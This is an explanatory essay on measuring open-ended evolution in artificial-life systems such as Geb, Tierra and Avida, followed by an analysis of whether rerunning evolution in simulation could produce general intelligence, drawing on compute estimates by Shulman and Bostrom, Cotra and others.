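Researchers have had trouble agreeing on what an open-ended system must keep producing. *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, 2024) describes two attempts to settle this. A workshop in York separated the ongoing generation of adaptive novelty from the ongoing growth of complexity. The later Tokyo types merged most of both into one type, the ongoing generation of interesting new kinds of entities and interactions. They kept separate types for evolution that becomes better at evolving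 and for repeated major transitions.

Novelty, complexity and adaptation can each grow without the others. A population without selection produces new programs for as long as copying errors occur, but they are no better adapted than the old ones. Programs can also grow longer without performing any better, which is called bloat, while Tierra's programs adapted by shrinking. A test based on novelty alone would therefore count random drift as open-ended evolution, and a test based on size would count bloat.

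Adaptation can also cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Each new champion beats the previous one, but the population keeps returning to where it began.

Another approach, used in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), is to call a system open-ended if it keeps surprising an outside observer. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, also suspect that the idea is partly subjective. They point out that gears on a bicycle are an innovation only in a world with hills and for people who want to climb them. The drawback of relying on an observer is that two observers can disagree about whether the same run is open-ended.

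### Counting what persists

Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, proposed a measure that doesn't require anyone to judge individual inventions. They count how long each component of a population lasts, assuming that useful components last longer. A component can be a gene, a whole genotype or, in the fossil record, a family of species. A component's activity rises by one for each time step it exists. Total activity is the sum over all components present, and mean activity is that total divided by the number of components (the diversity).

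Components can also last through luck, so the software runs a second population without selection, called the neutral shadow, for comparison. Whenever an organism in the real population reproduces or dies, a randomly chosen organism in the shadow does the same. Both populations have the same mutation rate, so the shadow shows how long components last when usefulness makes no difference.

Suppose that after 100 steps the real run contains four genotypes, aged 90, 60, 8 and 2. The total activity is 160 and the mean is 40. The shadow contains five genotypes, aged 6, 4, 3, 1 and 1, with a total of 15 and a mean of 3. Selection then explains 40 − 3 = 37 of the real run's mean.

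A high mean could come entirely from old successes, so Bedau and colleagues also measure new activity. They find the age at which a component is equally likely to come from the real run or the shadow, and count only components whose ages fall in a narrow range around it. If the range in this example is 7 to 9, only the genotype aged 8 counts, and the new activity is 8/4 = 2. The shadow has no genotype in that range, so luck doesn't account for the result.

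These measurements define three classes of long-term behaviour:

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptive activity | Bounded | Zero | Zero | Any neutral shadow |
| 2: bounded | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Echo, at some settings |
| 3: unbounded | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | Families in the fossil record |

In class 2, useful components keep appearing but the system loses old ones at a similar rate, whereas in class 3 they accumulate. A quantity counts as "unbounded" only if it grows at least in proportion to time, so a total that grew with the square root of time would count as bounded even though it would rise forever. No finite run can show what happens in the limit, so researchers judge from the shape of the curves.

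Echo is a model by the computer scientist John Holland in which agents fight, trade, mate and collect resources. Bedau and colleagues varied its mutation rate, the frequency of interactions and the tax on resources, and found class 1 or class 2 at every setting they tried. The fossil record fell into class 3 in both a data set of 7,111 families and one of 3,358 families of marine animals.

This comparison may overstate the difference between Echo and life on Earth. Recent rocks yield more fossils than old ones, which makes diversity seem to grow, a problem Bedau and colleagues acknowledge. They also did not subtract a shadow from the fossil data, because they took a family's appearance in the record as evidence that it was well adapted. Echo's world consisted of a single site. The result shows that Echo stops accumulating adaptations, but comparing one small site with a planet cannot explain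 why.

### Standstill in Tierra and Avida

Tierra's programs soon stopped shrinking. Later improvements such as loop unrolling were better ways of doing what the ancestor already did. The explosion of diversity Ray had hoped for did not come, even after he ran Tierra across a network of computers to give its programs a richer environment.

*A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems* (Bedau, Snyder and colleagues, 1997) compares activity statistics from the fossil record with those from Evita, a system similar to Tierra, and Bugs, a model of agents that move around a grid. Total activity and diversity rose strongly in the fossil record, but not in Evita or Bugs. Evita is an imperfect substitute for Tierra because it has no parasites, and the contest between parasites and hosts drove much of Tierra's early evolution.

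In Avida, a standstill is partly a result of the design. Once a program performs all nine rewarded logic functions, no other calculation earns it more running time, so it can become fitter only by copying itself more efficiently. The experiment by Lenski and colleagues provides little evidence about what happens then, because fewer than half of the populations evolved the hardest function before their runs ended. A longer list of tasks would only delay this point, because any list a person writes is finite.

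### Geb and the activity test

Alastair Channon, a computer scientist now at Keele University, built a system called Geb that works without such a list. Its world is a grid of 20 × 20 squares with room for 400 agents. Each agent's genome contains rules for growing a small neural network, which takes its inputs from the networks of nearby agents. The outputs can make the agent turn, move forward, kill the agent in front of it or reproduce with that agent. Nothing in the software scores the agents. Whether an agent leaves offspring depends on what the others do, so when some agents improve, leaving offspring becomes harder for the rest.

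Channon first claimed that Geb's evolution was unbounded in *Passing the ALife test* (2001), and gave the details in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* (2006). The components were the growth rules that agents actually used. In a typical run of six million time steps and more than 580 million births, rules lasted much longer than in the shadow, and useful new ones kept arriving.

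However, the number of different rules in use stayed bounded, so Geb did not match class 3 as the table defines it. It still qualified because its mean activity kept rising, which also makes total activity unbounded. Bedau and colleagues had mentioned this possibility in a footnote and said they had never observed it.

Channon then looked for faults in the test he had passed. One was that the shadow population drifts over millions of steps of random selection until it no longer resembles the real population, so it no longer shows how luck would affect the real one. Another was that a single permanent component can make the mean rise forever. If 50 rules are in use and one of them survives all six million steps, that rule alone adds 120,000 to the mean.

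Channon's revised test resets the shadow to a copy of the real population every 1,000 steps. A rule gains a point if it survives the next 1,000 steps in the real run but not in the shadow, and loses a point if the reverse happens. If a rule persists through 1,000 intervals and random selection would have eliminated it in 40 of them, it scores 40 rather than 1,000. Channon also required the median activity to keep rising, which a single permanent rule cannot cause.

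Geb passed again. Of the 20 new runs, 15 behaved this way, three almost died out and two stagnated. Channon also reports that Stout and Spector tried to make deliberately lifeless systems pass the revised test. They used populations that drifted at random, populations with a fixed goal and populations whose goal changed at regular intervals, and none passed. This is good evidence that random change alone is not enough to pass the test.

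It is harder to say what Geb's agents had learned. The first successful agents turned in circles while trying to kill and reproduce, and kept one another active through their network connections. Later agents could turn to face the circling ones and attack them. Channon could say only that the agents that followed shared characteristics with earlier ones but were different, because their networks had become too complicated to interpret.

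Stanley and colleagues find Geb's pass unsatisfying for this reason. They write that an observer of artificial worlds of this kind could see creatures learning to chase each other or grow faster, but little else of interest. Such impressions are weak evidence against Geb, because its agents might do things that nobody has recognised. But the statistics show only that useful rules persist and that new ones arrive, which could happen without the agents gaining any major ability.

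### A world with too little to exploit

Adami attributed Tierra's standstill to its simple world, where a program that copies itself efficiently has almost nothing left to adapt to. The essay *Artificial Life, Artificial Intelligence* argues that artificial worlds in general stall for the same reason, rather than because selection is weak.

Avida supports this explanation. Its programs copy themselves much as Tierra's do, but they evolved the ability to perform logic operations when its designers added rewards for them. The same experiment shows the limits of this remedy, since the programs evolved the abilities that the designers had chosen to reward.

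Organisms might supply new challenges for one another without a designer. Geb is consistent with this idea, but evolution stayed bounded in Echo and Bugs, where agents also interact. A recent test was no more encouraging. In *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, de Pinho and Sinapayen (2026) applied Channon's procedure to the Tree of Life Simulation, in which agents on a 50 × 50 grid eat one another, spend energy and reproduce. The components were individual trait values, such as a speed of 3.

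The simulation ran 20 times, for two million steps each. Before the shadow was subtracted, total activity appeared to grow without limit in eight runs and levelled off in four, while the trend in the other eight was unclear. After the shadow was subtracted, total and median activity were bounded in all 20 runs, and new activity was almost always zero. Totals and medians tended to fall below zero, possibly because random selection preserved more variety in trait values than natural selection did.

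De Pinho and Sinapayen classified the curves by eye, and they suggest that counting individuals or species instead of trait values might give a different result. Agents in their model inherit a fixed set of properties, including speed, lifespan, energy storage and sensors for detecting prey. Mutation can change the values of these properties but cannot create a new kind of property, so even an endless supply of new values would be a modest form of novelty. Taylor made a similar complaint about Tierra-like models in 1999, listing predefined organism structure and restricted ecological interactions among their problems.

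### Too little room, or too few organisms

A population may also stop producing new things because its organisms have no room to become more complicated, but this can't be the whole explanation. Avida's genomes can grow, and improvement slowed in Langdon's program trees even while they had room to spare.

Evolution can also stall because the population is too small. Geb's 400 places had room for only one or two species at a time. In 8 of Channon's 40 runs, the population either almost died out or got stuck when its only species stopped reproducing. When he introduced a few agents from other runs into one of the stuck populations, they quickly displaced the old ones. That population had stagnated for lack of variety, since the rules of the world still allowed much better agents.

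Channon later tested both limits together in *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb* (2019). He enlarged the world, which allows a larger population, and raised the maximum number of neurons per agent. He measured complexity as the number of genome segments involved in growing an agent's network, which are roughly its active genes. Complexity approached a ceiling when he raised only one limit, but kept growing across the whole range he tried when he raised both. This is strong evidence that population size and the cap on neurons had both limited complexity in Geb.

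The growth was only logarithmic, though. If w is the length of one side of the world and the neuron limit is 2w, the fitted formula comes to

active genes ≈ 10.2 + 1.87 × log₂(w/10).

The largest world in the experiment had w = 80, which gives about 16 active genes. Doubling w quadruples the number of places and doubles the number of neurons per agent, but adds fewer than two genes. In his 2024 paper, Channon extends the formula to a world with 6.4 quadrillion places and gets about 53 active genes. Humans, mice and the worm *C. elegans* each have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, which would take more than 10,000 doublings of w to reach at Geb's rate.

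Geb's genes are not equivalent to an animal's, and a formula fitted to small worlds may fail in large ones. Channon calls the enlarged world fanciful. But each of the runs used to fit the formula already took years of computing and billions of births, so scaling up the same system is a poor plan even if the formula is far off.

*Practical Steps Toward Indefinite Scalability* (2020) cites this work as evidence that available computing limits artificial life at least in part. That reading is fair because more computing raised Geb's ceiling, but no one has shown that it removes a standstill in any of these systems. According to Channon, Geb was still the only system tested for this kind of scaling by 2024.

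Longer runs alone have not ended a standstill either. The populations in Jha and colleagues' energy experiments stabilized before their long runs ended. Langdon's programs were still improving late in their runs, but only at the fixed task of predicting a chaotic series.

### A goal that misleads the search

A goal can end a search early if it is easier to satisfy than its author realised. *The artificial life lesson*, a software company's retrospective from June 2026, describes virtual creatures that Karl Sims evolved in 1994. He rewarded their average speed over ten seconds, and many evolved into tall, rigid bodies that gained speed by falling over. Evolving legs from those bodies would have taken a long, indirect series of changes.

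Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argued that a goal can mislead a search even when it is set correctly. Suppose robots have to reach an exit on the far side of a wall and are scored on how close they get. One drives straight into the wall and stops two metres from the exit. Another turns towards the open end of the wall and stops ten metres away. Selection by score favours the first robot, although the second is on the only route out.

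Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal while choosing parents. It describes each candidate's behaviour in numbers, such as the position where a robot stops, and compares it with the behaviours of other candidates and of earlier ones kept in an archive. The novelty score is the average distance to the k most similar behaviours:

novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k) / k.

If k = 3 and the nearest earlier robots stopped 1, 2 and 6 metres away, the score is 3. Once many robots have stopped at the wall, another one there scores almost zero. The search then favours robots that end up elsewhere, and some of them may get round the wall.

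Stanley and colleagues report that novelty search evolved walking in simulated two-legged robots, even though it never rewarded good walking. On average, these robots walked significantly better than those from a search that selected for walking. But someone still had to decide which differences in behaviour counted as novel, and a poor choice could fill the archive with useless variety.

Removing the goal doesn't make a search endless. Stanley and colleagues say that even sophisticated algorithms designed to diverge soon run out of new things to find. A misleading goal also can't explain why Tierra stopped producing new things, because its programs evolved without a goal.

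POET, which Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2019, is designed to keep supplying the search with new problems. It maintains a collection of obstacle courses, each paired with a simulated two-legged walker that learns to cross it. It makes new courses by altering existing ones, and keeps those that differ from earlier courses and are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. It also tests walkers on one another's courses and replaces a course's current walker if another does better on it.

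POET produced walkers that could cross some very difficult courses on which direct training failed. The walkers had learned useful skills on other courses, much as programs in the Z80 soup reached hard tasks through easier niches.

The original POET built its courses from a few kinds of obstacle, such as gaps and stumps, so it ran short of new challenges. An enhanced version from 2020 could generate a much wider range of terrain, and after the original had slowed down, it kept producing new courses that its walkers could cross. The enhanced version also used different methods to measure novelty and move walkers between courses, so the terrain may not fully explain the difference. In both versions, people designed the walker's body and set the goal of crossing the course.

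## Could evolutionary search on present hardware reach general intelligence?

If evolution stalls partly because populations are small, computers built for AI might help. In *Trackable Island-model Genetic Algorithms at Wafer Scale*, Moreno, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran a genetic algorithm on the Cerebras CS-2, whose processor is a single silicon wafer with 850,000 small cores. Each core held 32 agents, exchanged a few with its neighbours and selected each parent by drawing five agents at random and taking the best.

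On 562,500 cores, a million generations took just under a minute, which is 17,688 generations per second or about 1.5 billion a day. On 1,600 cores the speed was almost the same, so adding cores enlarged the population without slowing it down. If this holds for the whole wafer, the hourly total is

850,000 × 32 × 17,688 × 3,600 ≈ 1.7 × 10^15 replications.

Moreno and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation. At that speed, the wafer would match a desktop computer's daily total of Avida births in less than half a millisecond.

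But the agents on the wafer did nothing. Each consisted of 128 bits, with 32 storing a number that served as its fitness and 96 recording its ancestry. The core scored an agent by reading the number. Mutation lowered the number in a third of all replications and, in half the runs, also raised it in 0.3 per cent of replications. In a longer paper, *Trackable Agent-based Evolution Models at Wafer Scale* (2024), Moreno and colleagues call this fitness function trivial. It was enough to test a way of reconstructing family trees from the survivors, but the speed they measured is the speed of copying and ranking numbers.

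An agent that behaves takes far more computation to test. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), where TAI stands for transformative AI, assumes that the nervous system of a nematode, a tiny worm, performs about 10,000 operations per second. Testing one such worm for a simulated day would take 86,400 × 10,000 ≈ 9 × 10^8 operations. If a core performs very roughly a billion operations per second, it could test about one worm per second, compared with 566,000 of the simple agents. The worm's 7,500 connections, at four bytes each, would also fill most of the core's 48 kilobytes of memory. The whole wafer would then test about 3.5 billion worms an hour instead of 1.7 × 10^15 simple agents. This estimate covers only the worms' nervous systems, and simulating their bodies and environment would take more computation.

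### The argument from evolution

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have both argued that human-level AI is feasible because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, and engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. Moravec compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people built aeroplanes.

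Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate two versions of the argument from evolution. In the first, evolution's success suggests that the problem is not extremely difficult, so engineers will probably solve it by some method. This version needs no estimate of computing power, but it relies on a confidence in engineers that has to come from somewhere else, and someone with enough of that confidence doesn't need the argument.

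The second version concerns evolutionary search itself and has three premises:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is not extremely hard for an evolutionary process.
3. Computers will soon be fast enough to match, within a human timescale, the amount of selection that took place in our evolutionary past.

Evolutionary search on such computers could therefore produce human-level intelligence, meaning systems that match or exceed people in virtually all mental tasks. Nobody disputes the first premise. The second is the hardest to check. The third can be checked with arithmetic, although the inputs are very uncertain.

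### Adding up evolution's computation

Shulman and Bostrom count only nervous systems, on the view that these contain the important ideas for AI. They start with insects, of which about 10^19 are alive at any time. Giving every insect as many neurons as a fruit fly (10^5) makes 10^24 neurons, a deliberately high figure because many insects have only a few thousand. They add a factor of ten for all other animals:

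10^19 × 10^5 × 10 = 10^25 neurons.

The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on how detailed the model is. A very simple model needs about 1,000 FLOP for each second of simulated time. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, needs 1.2 million. Also dividing the neuron into many compartments multiplies that by another 1,000 to 10,000. Models that treat groups of neurons together need 100 to 1,000 times less computation than the very simple model.

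Shulman and Bostrom then estimate that simulating a billion years of this in one year would take a computer running at 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP per second, but the figures they list give a low end of 10^34. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10^16. Ordinary computers had been taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as fast, so at that rate even 10^34 was some 120 years away.

These figures are speeds. To compare them with other estimates, it is easier to use the total amount of computation. A billion years is about 3 × 10^16 seconds, so with simple neurons the total is

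10^25 neurons × 3 × 10^16 seconds × 1,000 FLOP per second = 3 × 10^44 FLOP.

Cotra wanted to forecast when it would become affordable to train a transformative model, one with an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution. Evolution was one of six yardsticks in her forecast. She dated the first neurons to about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. She assumed that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode and that 10^21 such animals were alive at any time. This gives

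10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second = 10^41 FLOP.

Cotra estimates computation per animal, whereas Shulman and Bostrom estimate it per neuron. Her worms have about 300 neurons each, so her figure is about 30 operations per neuron per second, well within Shulman and Bostrom's range. At that rate, their insects would add about three times as much computation as her worms. This difference hardly matters, because the inputs are uncertain by factors of a thousand. Cotra says she spent less time on this estimate than on any of the others. She gave about a 10 per cent chance that a transformative model built with 2020 methods would need even more computation than this.

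Another approach, which Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) describe in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, starts from energy. Ege Erdil took the Earth's yearly energy budget to be 4 × 10^24 joules and calculated how many bits of information it could erase at the physical minimum energy per bit. He then made large deductions, because living things work far above that minimum and most sunlight never reaches them, and arrived at 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical minimum with the efficiency of a human body and got 2 × 10^40 FLOP.

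| Estimate | Main assumption | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and Schmidt | Energy used as efficiently as in a human body | 2 × 10^40 |
| Cotra | 10^21 worms at 10^4 FLOP per second | 10^41 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, cheapest neurons | 1 FLOP per neuron per second | 3 × 10^41 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, simple neurons | 1,000 FLOP per neuron per second | 3 × 10^44 |
| Erdil | Physical minimum, with deductions | 10^45 |
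| Shulman and Bostrom, Hodgkin–Huxley neurons | 1.2 million FLOP per neuron per second | 4 × 10^47 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, most detailed neurons | 10^10 FLOP per neuron per second | 4 × 10^51 |

Two of these estimates start from the same amount of sunlight but differ by a factor of 50,000. The choice of neuron model alone accounts for a factor of ten billion, and no one knows how much of a neuron's detail matters for intelligence.

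### The distance from today's training runs

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on Cotra's forecast, puts the training of GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, at about 10^23 FLOP. It gives the growth in computing for the largest training runs as 3.6-fold a year. Six years of such growth would lead to about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026. Even with a more generous 5 × 10^26, Cotra's estimate for evolution is larger by a factor of

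10^41 / (5 × 10^26) = 2 × 10^14.

At 3.6-fold growth a year, closing this gap would take about 26 years, and at fivefold growth about 20. Because the growth is exponential, even a much higher estimate of the computation needed adds little to the time. Shulman and Bostrom's simple neurons need 3,000 times as much computation, which would increase the time at 3.6-fold growth from 26 years to 32.

Growth at this rate is very unlikely to last that long, since much of it comes from companies spending more money and training for longer. At the pace of hardware improvement that Shulman and Bostrom describe, computers would become about 7,000 times as fast in 26 years. Spending and training time together would have to supply the remaining factor of about 30 billion. If both stayed at today's level, hardware improvements would take almost a century to close the gap.

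Better algorithms might shorten the wait. According to the retrospective, they make neural network training about three times as efficient each year. If worm simulations became more efficient at the same pace, the total yearly improvement would be a factor of 10.7 and the gap would close in 14 years, but there is no reason to expect that they would.

### The cost of a world

All these figures are for brains, but evolution also needed an environment. In her review of Cotra's report, Jennifer Lin writes that rerunning evolution would also require a complex world, bodies that connect the brains to it, and a space of possible brain designs as rich as the one evolution searched.

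Simulating the environment could take a negligible or an overwhelming amount of computation. Nuño Sempere suggested two existing simulations as reference points. The hardware for the video game Minecraft can perform about 5 × 10^11 operations per second, and a computer that simulated the Earth's atmosphere performed 4 × 10^13. Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that running these for a billion years would take between 5 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^29 FLOP, which is negligible compared with 10^41.

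However, this assumes that all the animals share one such world. Minecraft's hardware provides the surroundings for one player. If each of Cotra's 10^21 worms needed surroundings of that quality, simulating the world would take 50 million times as much computation as simulating the worms' brains, and the total would rise to 5 × 10^48 FLOP. A blogger writing as Meandering Moose proposed simulating every atom and estimated that this would take 10^60 FLOP, even with an implausibly low one operation per atom per second.

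Shulman and Bostrom think the best environment for evolving intelligence is unlikely to be a close imitation of nature. An artificial one could reward abstract reasoning directly and leave out everything else. This is reasonable, but evolution in Tierra, Echo and similar systems stalled in worlds that offered little to adapt to. Nobody has shown how simple a world can be and still lead to general intelligence. Using robots in the real world would avoid the simulation, but Shulman and Bostrom point out that repeating important steps of evolution in real time might take millions of years.

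Cotra also notes that for early ancestors with very few neurons, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system. Eric Baum, whose book *What is Thought?* Shulman and Bostrom cite, argued that some developments relevant to AI came before nervous systems, because the way genomes are organised makes useful mutations more likely. He estimated very roughly that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. At 10^15 replications an hour, the wafer would need about 100 billion years to produce 10^30 agents, even ones that do nothing.

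### Why our own existence proves so little

The estimates so far assume that evolution needs only one Earth to produce human-level intelligence. If such intelligence arises on only one in a million planets with life, a rerun of Earth's history would probably fail to produce it, and someone who wanted a reliable result would have to simulate about a million planets.

Because of an observation selection effect, we can't infer from our own existence whether intelligence evolves easily or only by extraordinary luck. Whether it evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000, everyone who wonders about the question lives on a planet where it evolved, so they would observe the same thing in either case.

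Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such situations, and Shulman and Bostrom work through the two leading approaches. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were drawn at random from all observers of a certain kind, such as all intelligent beings. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence for theories that predict more observers.

In one example, a fair coin decides how many people there will be, each in a numbered room. Heads means ten people and tails means 1,000. You find that your room is one of the first ten. On the self-sampling assumption, you were certain to be in one of those rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1 in 100 chance if it landed tails, so heads is 100 times as likely as tails. If you also accept the self-indication assumption, tails was 100 times as likely as heads before you saw your room number, because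 it puts 100 times as many people in your position. The two factors cancel, leaving heads and tails equally likely.

The self-indication assumption implies, almost without evidence, that intelligence evolves easily. A universe where it does contains vastly more observers like us, which makes that universe vastly more probable under the assumption. But the same reasoning makes it certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, provided that this had any prior probability at all. Many people would see that as a reason to reject the assumption. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, our existence is not evidence about how easily intelligence evolves, so the answer has to come from the details of evolutionary history.

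### What octopuses and crows add

One such detail is convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability independently. The selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved among our own ancestors, not that anything similar evolved in other lineages.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a small wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large brains, memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves, and one captive crow bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food. Elephants separated from our line about 100 million years ago and may be comparable to great apes in some abilities.

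One theory might predict animals with complex learning and tool use outside the observers' own lineage on every planet with observers, while another predicts them on one such planet in 100. Finding them on Earth multiplies the odds of the first theory relative to the second by 100. The same evidence would practically rule out a theory that predicted them on one planet in a billion. So the step from a wormlike animal to complex learning and tool use was probably not extremely hard, given the conditions on Earth.

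In slides on the same subject, Shulman lists the possibilities that remain. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily. Getting there from the level of a chimpanzee, a crow or an octopus may be a hard step. Or the common ancestor's nervous system may have been unusually easy to build on, a stroke of luck that all its descendants would share.

The third possibility is hard to rule out. Eyes evolved many times, but always using light-sensitive proteins and some control genes that their common ancestor already had. Nervous systems may depend on a similar inheritance. Animal intelligence also may not scale up to general intelligence, just as the methods chess programs use to beat people are little use for anything else.

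As for the second possibility, Shulman and Bostrom point out that the first species to reach human-level intelligence may prevent others from following. The fact that only one species on Earth has reached it is therefore weaker evidence of a hard step than it seems. Humans have occupied the niche and caused many extinctions, which Shulman and Bostrom say include those of all other hominids.

### Counting the hard steps

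The timing of evolution provides a second clue, following an idea by the physicist Brandon Carter. A hard step, in his model, is one that would take longer on average than the whole period in which a planet can support life. On the rare planets where several hard steps all succeed in time, each was about equally likely to happen at any moment. If there were n of them, the chance that all were finished within the first fraction f of the habitable period is

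f^n.

Shulman and Bostrom put the Earth's habitable period at about 5.5 billion years, of which about 1.1 billion remain, so f, the fraction that has passed, is 0.8. With one hard step, 80 per cent of the planets that produce intelligence would do so as early as Earth did. That share falls to 51 per cent with three hard steps, 21 per cent with seven, about 1 per cent with 20, and two in ten billion with 100. Evolution on Earth therefore probably involved only a handful of hard steps. Under the model, it is also very unlikely that more than one of them occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

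This is useful to an engineer because it suggests that evolution made most of its progress without extraordinary luck. But the timing limits only the number of hard steps, not how hard each one was. A single step with a chance of one in 10^1000 would be consistent with the Earth's history. The model also leaves out dead ends. If a poor design for nervous systems usually appears early and takes over, most planets would never develop intelligence, but the timing on the few that did would look normal.

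According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Erdil estimated that the selection effect raises the computation needed to rerun evolution by a factor of up to a million. He used a model by the economist Robin Hanson. In its middle case, an expanding civilisation arises on only one planet in 10^20. The correction can be much smaller than 10^20 because one long run is more likely to succeed than many short runs that use the same total computation. The chance of completing n hard steps grows with the nth power of the time available. If there are six steps, running the simulation about 2,000 times as long makes success 2,000^6, or nearly 10^20, times as likely. With three steps, the same gain would require running it almost five million times as long.

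Erdil also gave an argument for making no correction. In Hanson's model, the last hard step probably happened around 300 million years ago, while the abilities that matter for general intelligence may all have evolved in the last ten million years. However, this argument would only apply to a simulation that started with something like an ape. Cotra's figure covers a rerun from the first neurons, which would still have to get through any earlier hard steps.

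### What engineers could save

There are also good reasons to think the estimates are far too high. Natural selection doesn't specifically favor intelligence. A better brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and in a dangerous environment an animal may die before it benefits from what it has learned. Much of evolution consists of other adaptations, such as those of immune systems and parasites to each other. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal.

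An engineer could avoid much of this waste. The search could reward intelligence directly and raise the difficulty gradually, so that useful intermediate steps always exist. In Avida, EQU evolved only when such steps were rewarded. The search could also test each candidate for minutes instead of a lifetime, and use smaller populations with less noisy scores. Because engineers can supply electricity, the search doesn't have to evolve an energy supply, as cells did. But engineers can skip a stage only if they can supply its result themselves, and they can't supply a brain with the abilities of an octopus.

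Shulman and Bostrom say nobody knows whether these savings would amount to 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Applied to Cotra's 10^41 FLOP, these figures lead to very different conclusions. A saving of five orders of magnitude would leave 10^36 FLOP, still two billion times the largest run assumed above. Ten would leave 10^31, or 20,000 times that run, which the largest runs would reach in under eight years if they grew 3.6-fold a year. Twenty-five would leave 10^16, about as much arithmetic as Langdon and Banzhaf used in a single attempt to fit a sixth-degree formula.

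Cutting the required computation by about 15 orders of magnitude would bring a rerun of evolution within reach of present hardware. No experiment has come close to demonstrating such a reduction, but none has ruled it out. Shulman and Bostrom themselves doubted that the reduction would be large enough for the second version of the argument to succeed. Their doubt still seems justified, since each known improvement would reduce the computation by a few orders of magnitude at most, and the improvements may overlap. For example, a smaller population needs less computation per generation but also finds fewer useful mutations.

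### What gradient training changes

AI has meanwhile advanced through neural networks trained by gradient descent, which uses backpropagation to calculate the direction in which to change each weight. In a network with a million weights, testing a small change to each one separately would take a million runs. Backpropagation provides the same information with about as much computation as a few runs. Natural selection gets much less information from each trial, because an organism's success or failure doesn't reveal which of its genes were responsible.

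Cotra's evolution yardstick assumes that human methods are hardly more efficient than natural selection starting from a random network of a few dozen neurons. She considered this unlikely and gave more weight to yardsticks for scaled-up neural networks, whose middle estimates ranged from 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that her central bet was right, because AI has improved since 2020 mainly through more computing and steadily better algorithms. Her timeline was too long partly because she expected algorithms to improve by about 30 per cent a year, but training efficiency roughly tripled each year.

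Because developers can train capable systems directly, the computation needed to rerun evolution matters much less for forecasting AI, and evolution's 10^41 FLOP is at most a loose upper limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky had gone further, arguing that forecasters should discard all such estimates because new methods would make them irrelevant. Gradient training is one method whose computing needs are hard to infer from evolution's, though it already existed when Cotra wrote, and her forecast relied on it.

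The success of trained models also supports the first version of the argument from evolution, in which creating intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers. The selection effect doesn't apply to this evidence, because observers would exist whether or not gradient training worked. The support is limited, however, because the models learn from the products of an intelligence that evolution had already made. Cotra estimates that GPT-3 trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of reading, in text that people had written. Evolutionary search depends on the same human work when a language model proposes the changes. The models' success is therefore evidence that intelligence can be learned from human examples with a practical amount of computation, but it can't be used to estimate how much computation a search without such examples would need.

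Gradient training does almost nothing to select for self-maintenance. The training software adjusts a network to predict text or solve tasks, and saves the weights whether or not the network could keep itself running. Evolution kept no saved copies, so every ancestor of every intelligent animal had to survive long enough to reproduce. A rerun of evolution from the first neurons would therefore select for survival at every step, and for intelligence only where it helped animals survive and reproduce.
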